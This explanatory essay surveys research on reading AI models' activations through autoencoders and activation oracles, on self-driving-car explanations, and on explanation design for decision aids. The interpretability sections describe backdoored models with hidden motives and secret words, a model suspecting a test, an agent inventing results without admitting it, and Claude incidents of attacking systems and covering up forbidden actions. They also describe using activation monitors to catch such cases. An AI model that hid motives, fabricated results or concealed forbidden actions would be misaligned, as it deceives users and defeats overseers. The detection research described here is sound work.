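If a description captures something the model is using, changing the activations to match an edited description should change what the model writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a rhyming couplet. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", Opus 4.6 ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activations at the line break, before it had written the second line, mentioned a rabbit.

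The researchers edited this description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. Then they added the difference to the model's activations at the line break and let the model finish the poem. When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house".

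This worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one comparing the man's hunger to "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The plan for the rhyme may be spread over several tokens, or may matter more at a layer other than the one the tool reads.

The successes might have a simpler explanation, which is that pushing the activations towards "mouse" makes the model write "mouse" whether or not it had been planning a rhyme. Another experiment mostly avoids this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and when the user asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one. After the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and altered the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Random changes to the activations had less effect. The edit didn't add any odd numbers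 for the model to repeat. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

These experiments are good evidence that parts of a description can correspond to something that influences the output, but not that the rest of the description is accurate. The description about the rabbit also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which appeared nowhere in the prompt.

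### Useful descriptions with false details

Invented details like the white jacket are common. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each description into claims and compared them with the text the target model was reading. Depending on the autoencoder, the text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 percent of the claims. In an example from the Qwen autoencoder, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

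The same descriptions were still very informative. A language model that saw only a description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6 percent of the time. The description that got the singer's name wrong still made clear that the text had just given someone's real name.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this follows from the training goal. The reconstructor needs enough information to identify the right activation, and a false description can provide it. At a party, "the man drinking champagne" may lead someone to the right guest even if he is drinking cider. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) similarly argues that the goal does not penalize a false addition that leaves the rebuilt activation unchanged.

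Scoring descriptions by the rebuilding error can also fail to reward a true and useful one. In an example from Lek and colleagues, an activation is equally likely to point in any of four directions, labeled north, south, east and west. A description that narrows these to east or west is informative. But east and west are opposites and average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before. Lek and colleagues therefore trained a version that rewards descriptions for narrowing down the possibilities. It kept much of the usual gain in usefulness from training, while false claims increased less.

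It is not clear whether ordinary training makes the false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat for their Claude models. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that the rate rose as the rebuilding improved.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to make the descriptions more accurate by having a judge model reward claims it could verify and penalize false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, false claims became rarer, but mainly because the descriptions became vague. For example, a passage about a playlist was described as a "music listing involving release or artist context". Applying the reward only in a short final phase made the claims substantially more accurate without losing as much detail.

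Until the tools improve, Anthropic's researchers rely on two rules of thumb. They trust themes more than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. They also trust a claim more if it recurs. In the explanations for the last ten tokens of a text, claims that appeared at several tokens were more often true than claims that appeared at only one.

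Both rules come from claims about the text, which a user could check by reading it. A user would need more help with claims about what the model was doing internally, and researchers have no comparable way to count how many of those are false. Some indirect evidence suggests that the descriptions contain more than the model can report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess the native language of people who had written essays in English. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays.

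### Activation oracles: asking a specific question

A natural language autoencoder describes whatever helps rebuild the activations, which may not be what the user wants to know. An activation oracle comes closer to giving explanations on request, because it is a language model that answers particular questions about another model's activations.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles for four models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and a question in ordinary English, such as whether a film review is positive. As the oracle processes the prompt, a program scales the recorded activations to match the size of the oracle's own activations at the placeholders, then adds the two together. The oracle then writes its answer.

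The oracle learned to answer questions about the target model's activations from about a million examples with known answers. Some examples asked about instructions the target model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others asked for the words just before or after the recorded activations. The researchers tested the oracle on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever using it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading activations.

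That is a clear improvement, but the success rate is still low. The researchers also warn that the oracle often guesses wrong and, because it never learned to express uncertainty, answers even when it has little information. Repeating the question improves accuracy but leaves most cases unanswered. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight responses agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 94.3 percent, but only 19.4 percent of cases produced enough agreement.

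An oracle may also use the activations to work out roughly what the surrounding text was, then answer from that, as any reader of the text could. For a question about an agent's edit, such an answer would add nothing to what the agent itself could say in reply to a side question.

The question can also cause problems by suggesting what kind of answer would sound right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording could shift scores by about 10 percent. One oracle produced a made-up story about memorable brand names when asked about a response to a query on bypassing electronic locks.

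The researchers consider an unprompted description stronger evidence because a question can prompt a guess. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model wrote any, and well before the user's message mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. If they had asked an oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, a "yes" could have been a guess prompted by the question. They would also have had to suspect this already in order to ask.

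### Finding the cause of an action

Describing what is in a model's activations does not by itself explain why the model acted. In Karvonen and colleagues' later study, which used edited prompts, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript from the model being tested and predicted whether a given change to the prompt would change that model's behaviour. In some runs it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a tool that lists active features. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two models tested. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

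The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But when that part of the prompt had caused the behaviour, the descriptions stated the connection in only 0.6 percent of cases. A description might mention both ripgrep and instructions about tools, and the Cursor user still wouldn't know whether the instructions had caused the edit.

Bazzani and Mossing had the same difficulty with hints. They marked the correct option in 30 multiple-choice questions, then marked a wrong one in the next question. When Qwen3-8B got that question wrong, a judge tried to tell from a description of its activations whether the mark had caused the error. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the autoencoder helped. One explanation they suggest is that activations may contain little information about what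 the model would have done under other circumstances. If so, better translation won't reveal whether the mark caused the error, and researchers would have to change the prompt and run the model again to find out.

The tools do better at finding something out of place, such as a motive implanted by training. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Anthropic reports that, even without access to the training data, automated investigators with an autoencoder identified the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent for those without one. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an implanted motive is noticeable because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, among many other things that the activations also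 reflect.

This suggests activity readers are better suited to some user questions than to others. A user who asks "Did you make this up?" is asking what the model was representing when it wrote a particular passage. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B office tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result and didn't admit it, the kind of omission an agent's closing message can hide. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records". Transcripts without an invented result triggered a false alarm only about 1 percent of the time. However, the detection rate varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use it to compare versions of the tool.

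### What it would cost to read every word

Each reading covers a single token and produces about 500 tokens of description. Consider an answer of 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. Describing all of it would take:

2,000 × 500 = 1,000,000 tokens

Karvonen and colleagues give a price of $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus. If descriptions of the model's internal activity cost the same per token as ordinary Opus output, describing the activity behind the whole answer would cost $25, compared with 5 cents for writing the answer itself.

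The delay depends on how many descriptions the company produces at once. At 50 tokens per second, each description takes 10 seconds. Producing all 2,000 would take more than five and a half hours one after another, or about 10 seconds with enough computers working in parallel. But the descriptions would total some 750,000 words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read them. Another model would have to condense them, and it could leave out the cause.

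Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. At the same per-token rate, reading a text of that length would cost $125, and reading a 200,000-token conversation with a coding agent would cost $2,500.

Reading only the tokens that seem relevant is much cheaper. Twenty tokens around the word "ripgrep" would cost 25 cents and could take seconds. But the relevant activations may be elsewhere, perhaps where the model first read its instructions. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, yet descriptions of 50 randomly chosen tokens from its response often did not mention this suspicion. Even descriptions of the tokens right next to the written suspicion did not reveal it.

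Bazzani and Mossing solve this by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. With 16 tokens per stretch, the 2,000-token answer would need 125 descriptions, which would cost about $1.56. Averaging made invented results easier to detect when the stretch was no longer than the invention, because the signal was present throughout. It made secret words harder to detect, since these showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply.

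The company also has to train the tool before anyone asks a question. For Gemma 3 27B, the main phase of training used 16 powerful processors for a day and a half, or 576 processor-hours. Training an activation oracle for the much smaller Qwen3-8B took 10 processor-hours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an autoencoder often still works after the target model is trained further, so a company may not need a new one for every update.

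### Anthropic's position in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, used to focus on explaining their mechanisms completely. In a 3 December 2026 update on the team's priorities, Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving more tractable than explaining the mechanisms completely, which has been difficult.

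Some of the demand comes from investigations of incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey notes that these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of its context led to its decision. Users ask similar questions about unexpected edits.

Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems built on tools that translate activations into text. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense, which is consistent with the tests above. A monitor can be useful even if it is often wrong about details, because it only has to flag cases that deserve a closer look. Investigators can then check logs, rerun the task or trace the computation. A user who received the same description as an answer would usually have to accept or reject it without those checks.

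Most users can't try this themselves because it requires access to a model's internal activations, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't give customers. But Anthropic has released trained autoencoders for several open models, and anyone can try them in a demonstration on the website Neuronpedia.

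## Explanations in a self-driving car, before and after a manoeuvre

Suppose a self-driving car travelling at 50 km/h brakes hard for no reason the passenger can see. The passenger needs a moment to ask why, and a spoken answer takes a few seconds more. If the car is already back up to speed, it travels more than 80 metres during a six-second exchange. Whatever caused the braking is now behind them, so the passenger can't check the answer against the scene. If the braking was a mistake, it is also too late to do anything about it. The passenger can't pause traffic to investigate, whereas someone using a coding agent can interrupt it and inspect its files.

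Most research on explanations in cars has therefore studied messages that play without waiting for a question. These messages answer what a passenger would probably ask, though they are not strictly explanations on demand. Researchers wrote the messages themselves in most of the experiments below, so the results show how people react to explanations but provide little evidence about their faithfulness.

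### Telling the driver what the car is doing, or why

In *Why did my car just do that?* (2014), Koo, Kwac and colleagues had 64 students drive a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. The students steered, but the car braked automatically when debris or a pedestrian suddenly appeared. A quarter of them got no message. The others heard one of three alerts about a second before the braking: "Car is braking", "Obstacle ahead", or "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead".

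Students who heard about the obstacle rated the car as more intelligent, helpful and reliable. Those who heard only "Car is braking" drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard about the obstacle. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only about the car's action made drivers feel the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to their steering.

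The road-edge result could be a false positive. Road-edge errors were the only one of six driving measures to show a significant effect, and six independent tests at the 5 percent threshold have about a one in four chance of producing at least one false positive. The results on emotions are even harder to use, because Koo and colleagues write that drivers felt worst about the combined message, but the averages they print indicate the opposite on the scale they describe.

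The messages also differed in length. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, "Obstacle ahead" takes less than a second to say and the combined message takes nearly three. The car would have started braking before the longer message finished, so the experiment varied timing as well as content.

### Seven seconds before, or one second after

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, tested timing directly. Their simulator represented a level 4 car, one that does all the driving itself under the conditions it was designed for. Each of 32 people took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events per drive:

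- In one drive, the car gave no explanations.
- In another, it explained each action seven seconds in advance, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."
- In another, it explained within a second after acting, for example "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes."
- In the remaining drive, it explained seven seconds in advance and then asked for permission.

People gave the car significantly higher trust ratings when it explained in advance than in any of the other drives. The average rating for the "before" and "after" drives together was not significantly higher than for the silent drive, so explaining in itself made no measurable difference to trust. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the drives. The car seemed less intelligent when it asked for permission than when it explained and then acted, although people ranked these two drives about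 equally when asked which they trusted most.

Du and colleagues point out that this fits earlier work. Studies that found a benefit had used advance explanations. Körber and colleagues gave explanations afterwards, and found that people felt they understood the car better but did not trust it significantly more.

However, each drive had different events, which could account for some of the difference in trust. For instance, the car explained its response to an approaching police vehicle before it acted, but explained its response to a truck that had stopped abruptly only after it acted. The simulated car also always behaved sensibly and explained itself correctly, so more trust was appropriate. The experiment therefore can't show whether an advance explanation would help a passenger notice that the car is about to do something wrong, which is the main practical reason to want one early.

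### When passengers can ask

Passengers in real traffic ask for explanations fairly rarely. In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) drove 29 people along a 14.8-kilometre route in a car that seemed to drive itself but was driven by a person behind a half-mirrored partition. The passengers could read, eat or use their phones, and said "now" whenever they wanted an explanation.

Passengers asked for an explanation 4.5 times on average in a ride of about half an hour. Two people never asked, and one asked 19 times. The most common subject was stopping (30 percent), followed by slowing down (23 percent). About half the requests were only for what the car was doing, and the rest were for both the action and the reason. Nobody wanted the reason alone, although "Obstacle ahead", which gives only a reason, worked well in Koo and colleagues' simulator. This may be because those drivers were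 watching the road, whereas these passengers spent 42 percent of the ride on their phones and may not have known what the car was doing.

Kim and colleagues also recorded the car's movements and the passengers' physical responses, such as pulse and skin conductance. These data were the most useful for predicting when a passenger would want an explanation. A car with such sensors might be able to start answering at about the time the passenger thinks of a question, but it would still have to work out what the question was.

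For *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) showed 17 participants 30-second videos of ordinary driving, near-crashes and crashes, and told them that the car was driving itself. The participants typed over 300 questions, which a researcher answered while posing as the car. Many were challenges to a decision, such as "Why did you advance when there was a car in front of us?" Others were about damage, or whether the car could drive safely in the dark. Participants typically followed a first question with three or four more, which would be hard to fit into a few seconds of driving.

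In a second study, 83 people watched six videos of crashes and near-crashes and took a quiz on what had happened. The median scores were:

| What people received after each video | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.7 |
| Answers to their own questions | 58.3 |
| A written explanation | 65.1 |
| A written explanation and answers to their questions | 65.1 |

Being able to ask questions did not measurably improve scores. People who could only ask may have missed important facts because they didn't know what to ask about, and 58 percent of their questions were not directly about the scene. But the researchers drew the quiz and the written explanation from the same notes about each video, which favoured the written explanation. Asking might be more useful to a passenger who wants to know one thing than these scores suggest.

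GPT-3, a 2022-era language model, generated the answers from those notes. It answered 95 percent of questions about the scene correctly, but this only means that its answers matched the notes. The videos showed human drivers, so no driving system had made a decision that an answer could describe. In one answer, GPT-3 explained that the car had come too close to the vehicle ahead because its attention was on communication. The note was probably about a distracted person, and GPT-3 presented it as the car's reason.

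### Speaking later, or not at all

If passengers want only a few explanations per ride, a car that explains everything will often interrupt them for nothing. Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When2Talk*, had 41 people ride as passengers in virtual reality. In one set of rides, a recorded message played at every event. In the other, the researchers had decided beforehand whether the message should play at once, 20 seconds later, or never. People rated each event from 1 to 7. In the table, the first number is for the immediate message and the second for the selective version:

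| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective version | Appropriate | Interrupting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 4.7 / 4.5 | 3.7 / 1.5 | 4.7 / 2.4 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 4.4 / 4.6 | 3.9 / 1.6 | 3.9 / 2.5 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | At once | 6.1 / 6.1 | 1.9 / 2.5 | 5.9 / 5.9 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | 20 seconds later | 4.2 / 5.2 | 4.0 / 2.6 | 4.0 / 4.2 |
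| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | 20 seconds later | 4.1 / 5.0 | 4.3 / 2.5 | 5.1 / 4.8 |
| Mild slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 3.7 / 5.2 | 4.4 / 2.2 | 3.6 / 2.4 |

People found messages about the arrival time and the drop-off point less interrupting and about as useful when they were delayed, since the information was still relevant 20 seconds later. The reason for a sudden stop becomes less useful much faster. The emergency-vehicle message and its timing were identical in both sets, yet people rated it slightly more interrupting in the selective set, so small differences elsewhere in the table may mean little.

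The interruption scores don't measure one drawback of silence, which a participant said "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". Average trust was the same for both versions, but people who already trusted self-driving cars were much more favourable to the selective one. A fixed policy on when to explain would probably annoy some passengers and worry others.

A continuous display avoids some of this, because the passenger can look at it the moment the car brakes. In *What and When to Explain?*, an on-road study with mixed-reality displays, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) found that a display of what the car had detected improved passengers' trust and awareness without adding mental effort, even when it gave no reasons. They also suggest using the estimated traffic risk to decide when to show explanations to passengers who find a constant display too much. But highlighting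 a pedestrian shows only that the car detected someone, and the car may have braked for something else.

### What happens when the explanation is wrong

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people videos of simulated drives. Each person saw nine scenes in three versions, with the same driving but different explanations. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". The second version gave a cyclist as the reason, and the third gave the wrong action as well: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road".

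| | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that confidence in the driving fell even though the driving had not changed. Confidence fell further when the wrongly described action would have caused an accident if the car had carried it out. Losing confidence seems sensible, though, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist might make a worse mistake at the next junction. Whether that inference is correct depends on where the message comes from. An error in the part of the system that recognizes pedestrians endangers everyone on the road, but an error in a separate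 program that only words the messages may not affect the driving.

These mistakes were also easy to catch because people were watching the scene and saw all three versions of it. A passenger looking at a phone would miss many of them. Even an attentive passenger could not catch the error if the car braked for a shadow but its explanation named a real pedestrian. That explanation would be plausible but unfaithful, and it would presumably score as well on these measures as a correct one.

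### What an advance explanation requires

Du and colleagues' results favour explaining early, but a real car can do so only if it has already detected the cause and chosen what to do. At 50 km/h, a car travels 97 metres in seven seconds. Explaining that far ahead is feasible for a diversion, or for a wide vehicle that the car has been following for a while. If a child steps out 20 metres ahead, the car would reach the child in 1.4 seconds without braking, and "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" takes about twice that long to say. The car will therefore nearly always explain an emergency stop during the stop or after it.

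An explanation given before a manoeuvre is also a prediction, because driving software keeps revising its plan as new sensor data arrive. Suppose a car approaching a parked van plays the message "Changing lanes, van ahead". Three seconds later a motorcycle comes up in the other lane, so the car brakes behind the van instead. The message matched the plan when it played, but it told the passenger the wrong action. This kind of error lowered ratings most in Kaufman and colleagues' study. It could not happen in Du and colleagues' simulator, because the researchers had scripted both the events and the messages.

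The car could reduce the risk in a few ways, each with a drawback. It could wait until it is nearly certain to carry out the manoeuvre, which shortens the warning. It could correct itself, which interrupts the passenger again when they may already be alarmed. Or it could play only "Van ahead", which remains true whatever the car does next. This is probably the safest option, but passengers in the on-road study always wanted to know the action.

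An explanation given after the manoeuvre is more likely to be accurate than one given beforehand, because the system can look up what the car did and what its sensors had detected. But by then the passenger can only use it to judge the rest of the ride.

### Driving models that produce words as well as actions

Some recent driving systems use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and produces both text and a path for the car to follow. Two examples are Wayve's LINGO-2, from 2024, and Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, from 2025. In principle, the network that drives the car could also answer a passenger's questions.

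Using the same network to drive and to write explanations doesn't guarantee that the explanations describe the driving decisions. If the model plans the path first and writes the text afterwards, the text is a self-explanation. If it writes the text first, as Alpamayo-R1 does, the text is reasoning text and may leave out factors that affected the decision. Writing the text first also takes time, and a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second.

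Training data is another source of trouble. Kim and colleagues' review of driving datasets lists BDD-X, which has 77 hours of video with written explanations of what the vehicle does. People wrote those explanations after watching someone else drive. A model trained on them learns which reasons an observer finds natural, as the text generator does in Jacovi and Goldberg's example.

Nvidia's training for Alpamayo-R1 rewards the model when the manoeuvre it describes matches the path it plans. This doesn't test whether the stated reason is the real one. A model that writes "slowing for the pedestrian" and then slows down would pass, even if it had reacted only to the brake lights of the car in front. Testing the reason would mean removing the pedestrian from the recorded images and running the model again, much as researchers delete a hint from a question. A manufacturer could do this thousands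 of times in a simulator, but even one such test on the actual scene would finish long after the passenger needed an answer.

### Whether the timing results apply to other systems

People do not prefer early explanations from every kind of AI. In *When to Explain?*, Chen, Liao and Sundar (2024) tested explanations given beforehand, afterwards, and at both times with 303 people, using AI systems with and without biased performance. Explanations beforehand seemed most valuable when the AI was biased, while people responded better to explanations afterwards when it was not. With either kind of AI, getting explanations at both times made people feel better able to judge how far to trust it, although they found some of the content redundant.

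A possible reason is that an early explanation works as a warning, which is most useful when something is likely to go wrong. A sudden manoeuvre gives a passenger something to prepare for even when the car is right to make it, whereas a person can read many other AI outputs and ask about them later at no risk. But the benefit Chen and colleagues found from giving both was in people's self-reported trust, so it doesn't show that people relied on the AI more often when it was right.

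Because the results depend so much on the situation, it makes sense to let a system choose when to explain as it runs. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, include this among nine requirements for self-explaining systems. They write t_E for the time of the explanation and t_X for the time of the event it explains. An explanation comes before the event if t_E < t_X, during it if t_E = t_X, and after it if t_E > t_X. A system should be able to explain at any of these times. The definition assumes that the event happens. If the car announces a lane change and then stays in its lane, there is no t_X to compare with t_E.

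Leue and colleagues also require that explanations follow from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings. They think such a model is achievable for the system, but accept that a model of the surroundings always simplifies. When a large neural network drives the car, even a provably correct model of the system is far out of reach.

The paper illustrates the requirements with an imagined traffic management system, which was not built or tested with users. In one example, the system tells a passenger about roadworks before the car changes route. In the other, an ambulance driver approaching a crowded junction asks for the safest way through. The system sends a route to the ambulance's navigation screen with live pictures of the junction, so the driver can check the route before following it.

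## How much detail users want and use: a smartwatch and other decision aids

A car passenger may have only a few seconds for an explanation. Someone glancing at a smartwatch has little more time, and the screen is too small for the paragraph a language model typically writes. *Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting a model's recommendations on a watch.

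In their study, 44 people watched 30-second videos from head-mounted cameras and imagined that they were wearing the camera. From a description of each video, GPT-4 had worked out what the wearer might want to do next on a device, such as open a playlist for running. The recommendation appeared on a simulated watch beside the video, and the participant accepted or dismissed it. Everyone saw ten recommendations in each of four versions:

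- **No explanation.**
- **Full text:** a written explanation that they could scroll through.
- **Labels:** four short items with icons, giving the goal, activity, object and location that GPT-4 had inferred.
- **Labels when needed:** the same four items, which appeared automatically only when the system was unsure of its recommendation. Otherwise people had to press a button to see them.

The table shows how each kind of explanation compared with none. The ratings are on a seven-point scale.

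| | Full text | Labels | Labels when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to accept or dismiss | +4.6 s | +1.9 s | +2.7 s |
| Recommendations accepted (percentage points) | −0.4 | +6.8 | +0.9 |
| Self-rated understanding of the AI | +1.11 | +1.03 | +0.83 |
| Satisfaction with the recommendations | +0.48 | +0.70 | +0.27 |

All three explanations slowed people down, but the labels added less than half as much time as the text. Self-rated understanding did not differ significantly between the three, but people rated the labels about half a point lower than the text as explanations, though this difference narrowly missed significance for the version that always showed the labels (p = 0.053). In interviews, 23 participants said the icons, or the connections between them, were hard to follow. Thirty complained that the full text was too long, and 31 said it was easy to understand because it sounded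 like a person talking, so at least 17 said both.

The labels were also the only version that significantly raised acceptance. This is not necessarily good, because the system was unsure about half of its recommendations and the study did not measure whether people accepted the right ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the icons made recommendations look trustworthy at a glance, leaving people less time to think them over.

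### Deciding when an explanation is needed

To show explanations only when needed, the watch had to estimate how likely each recommendation was to be right. GPT-4's own stated confidence was little help, as it had no significant correlation with human raters' judgments (0.17). The researchers therefore had GPT-4 answer five more times with more randomness, and calculated a value for each new answer:

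value = (c₀ + cᵢ) / 2 × sᵢ

Here c₀ is the stated confidence in the original answer, cᵢ is the stated confidence in the new one, and sᵢ is how similar the two answers are. If the original confidence is 0.9 and a new answer has a confidence of 0.7 but a similarity of 0.5, its value is 0.4. The final score is the average of the five values. In a check on 27 videos, this score correlated with the raters' judgments at 0.56, which is much better but leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained.

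With the button, participants were not significantly more satisfied with the recommendations than with no explanation at all. Thirty people disliked the extra effort, and one called the button "an unnecessary step". Yet 28 wanted more control over the length of explanations, which is hard to offer without a button of some kind.

The experiment also left out the delay in producing a recommendation. This took tens of seconds, so the researchers prepared all the recommendations in advance. On a real watch, that wait would matter far more than the few seconds of reading. They also did not test whether the labels matched GPT-4's computation. Three people rated how well each label supported the recommendation. The paper calls this faithfulness, but it is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

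### Hiding the recommendation as well

A button can help more when it hides the AI's recommendation as well as the explanation. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photos of meals and replace it with something similar in flavor but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavor. It was wrong a quarter of the time because it failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates.

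Some people saw the suggestion and explanation at once. Others had one of three designs meant to make them think first:

- **On demand:** the screen showed neither the suggestion nor the explanation until the person clicked "See AI's suggestion".
- **Update:** people made their own choice first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their mind.
- **Wait:** the suggestion and explanation appeared after 30 seconds.

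When the AI was wrong, people chose the ingredient to remove as follows:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | The three other designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| The AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |

Overreliance therefore fell from 64 to 48 percent, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI to mislead them. These figures pool the three designs, which did not differ significantly, and the researchers give no separate figure for the on-demand version. Overreliance on the complete answer, which also included the replacement, fell less, from 30 to 26 percent, and that drop was not significant.

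Across all the questions, the share of people who found the right ingredient hardly changed, at 56 percent with immediate suggestions and 57 percent with the other designs. Since the AI was right three-quarters of the time, these averages imply that people did worse when it was right:

0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 72 = 56

0.25 × 27 + 0.75 × 67 ≈ 57

When the AI's suggestion was correct, people's accuracy fell from roughly 72 to 67 percent, which cancelled most of the gain. The designs that made people think are most useful when following a wrong suggestion does more harm than ignoring a right one.

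People also found these designs more complex, and the extra effort seems to be why the designs helped. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they found hardest and liked and trusted least. Among the half of participants who said they enjoyed demanding thinking more, overreliance fell from 77 to 57 percent, but they liked and trusted the designs significantly less than immediate suggestions. In the other half, the fall from 50 to 37 percent was not significant, and neither were the differences in ratings. A company that chose its design by user ratings would probably drop the designs that helped people catch the most mistakes.

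In the on-demand version, one click revealed the suggestion and the reasons together, after the person had had a chance to look at the meal. The experiment therefore also can't show what happens when people see a suggestion immediately and request only the reasons, as they do with a chatbot or coding agent.

### Explanations that people barely read

Even when an explanation is on the screen, people may not read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered this by accident. Their participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, using information such as grades and tuition debt. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and made a final choice. Some groups got no explanation, while others were shown which facts had mattered most to the AI through highlighting, a bar chart, or text.

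To catch careless participants, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to choose the wrong answer. Among participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 percent did not follow the instruction. Some may have read it and ignored it, but people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8 percent of all cases.

These people were not simply clicking at random. Among the 283 included in the analysis, accuracy rose from 65.5 percent for first choices to 72.3 percent after they saw the AI's suggestion. Final decisions made in less than two seconds were right 75.1 percent of the time, compared with 66.8 percent for those that took more than 20 seconds, perhaps because people spent longer on harder cases.

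They looked for about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. The hidden instruction was in an easy case where everyone's first choice matched the AI's suggestion, so they had little reason to read on. This habit saves time, but people end up looking least closely at mistakes that they and the AI have both made.

The format of the explanation also affected how long people took. Compared with no explanation, they took 1.9 times as long with highlighting, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4 times as long with text. Text also made them much more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Among people without AI experience who read text explanations, 77 percent switched when the AI was right and they were wrong, but 73 percent also switched when they were right and the AI was wrong. For people with AI experience, the figures were 51 and 37 percent. The highlighting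 used a different AI from the text and bar charts, so part of the difference between formats could come from the AIs' suggestions.

### Better-sounding reasons, no better decisions

Text explanations could have failed because they were badly written. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied the writing style while keeping the length about the same. Their 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70 percent of the time. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

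As prompted, GPT-4o wrote its self-explanations after stating its predictions. To discourage skipping, the text appeared word by word, and people could not respond until it had finished.

None of the explanation styles significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it explained itself, but only the neutral explanations produced a significant increase over the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive ones may have been too forceful to be convincing. In a follow-up analysis, much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling good advice from bad than those who also saw an explanation.

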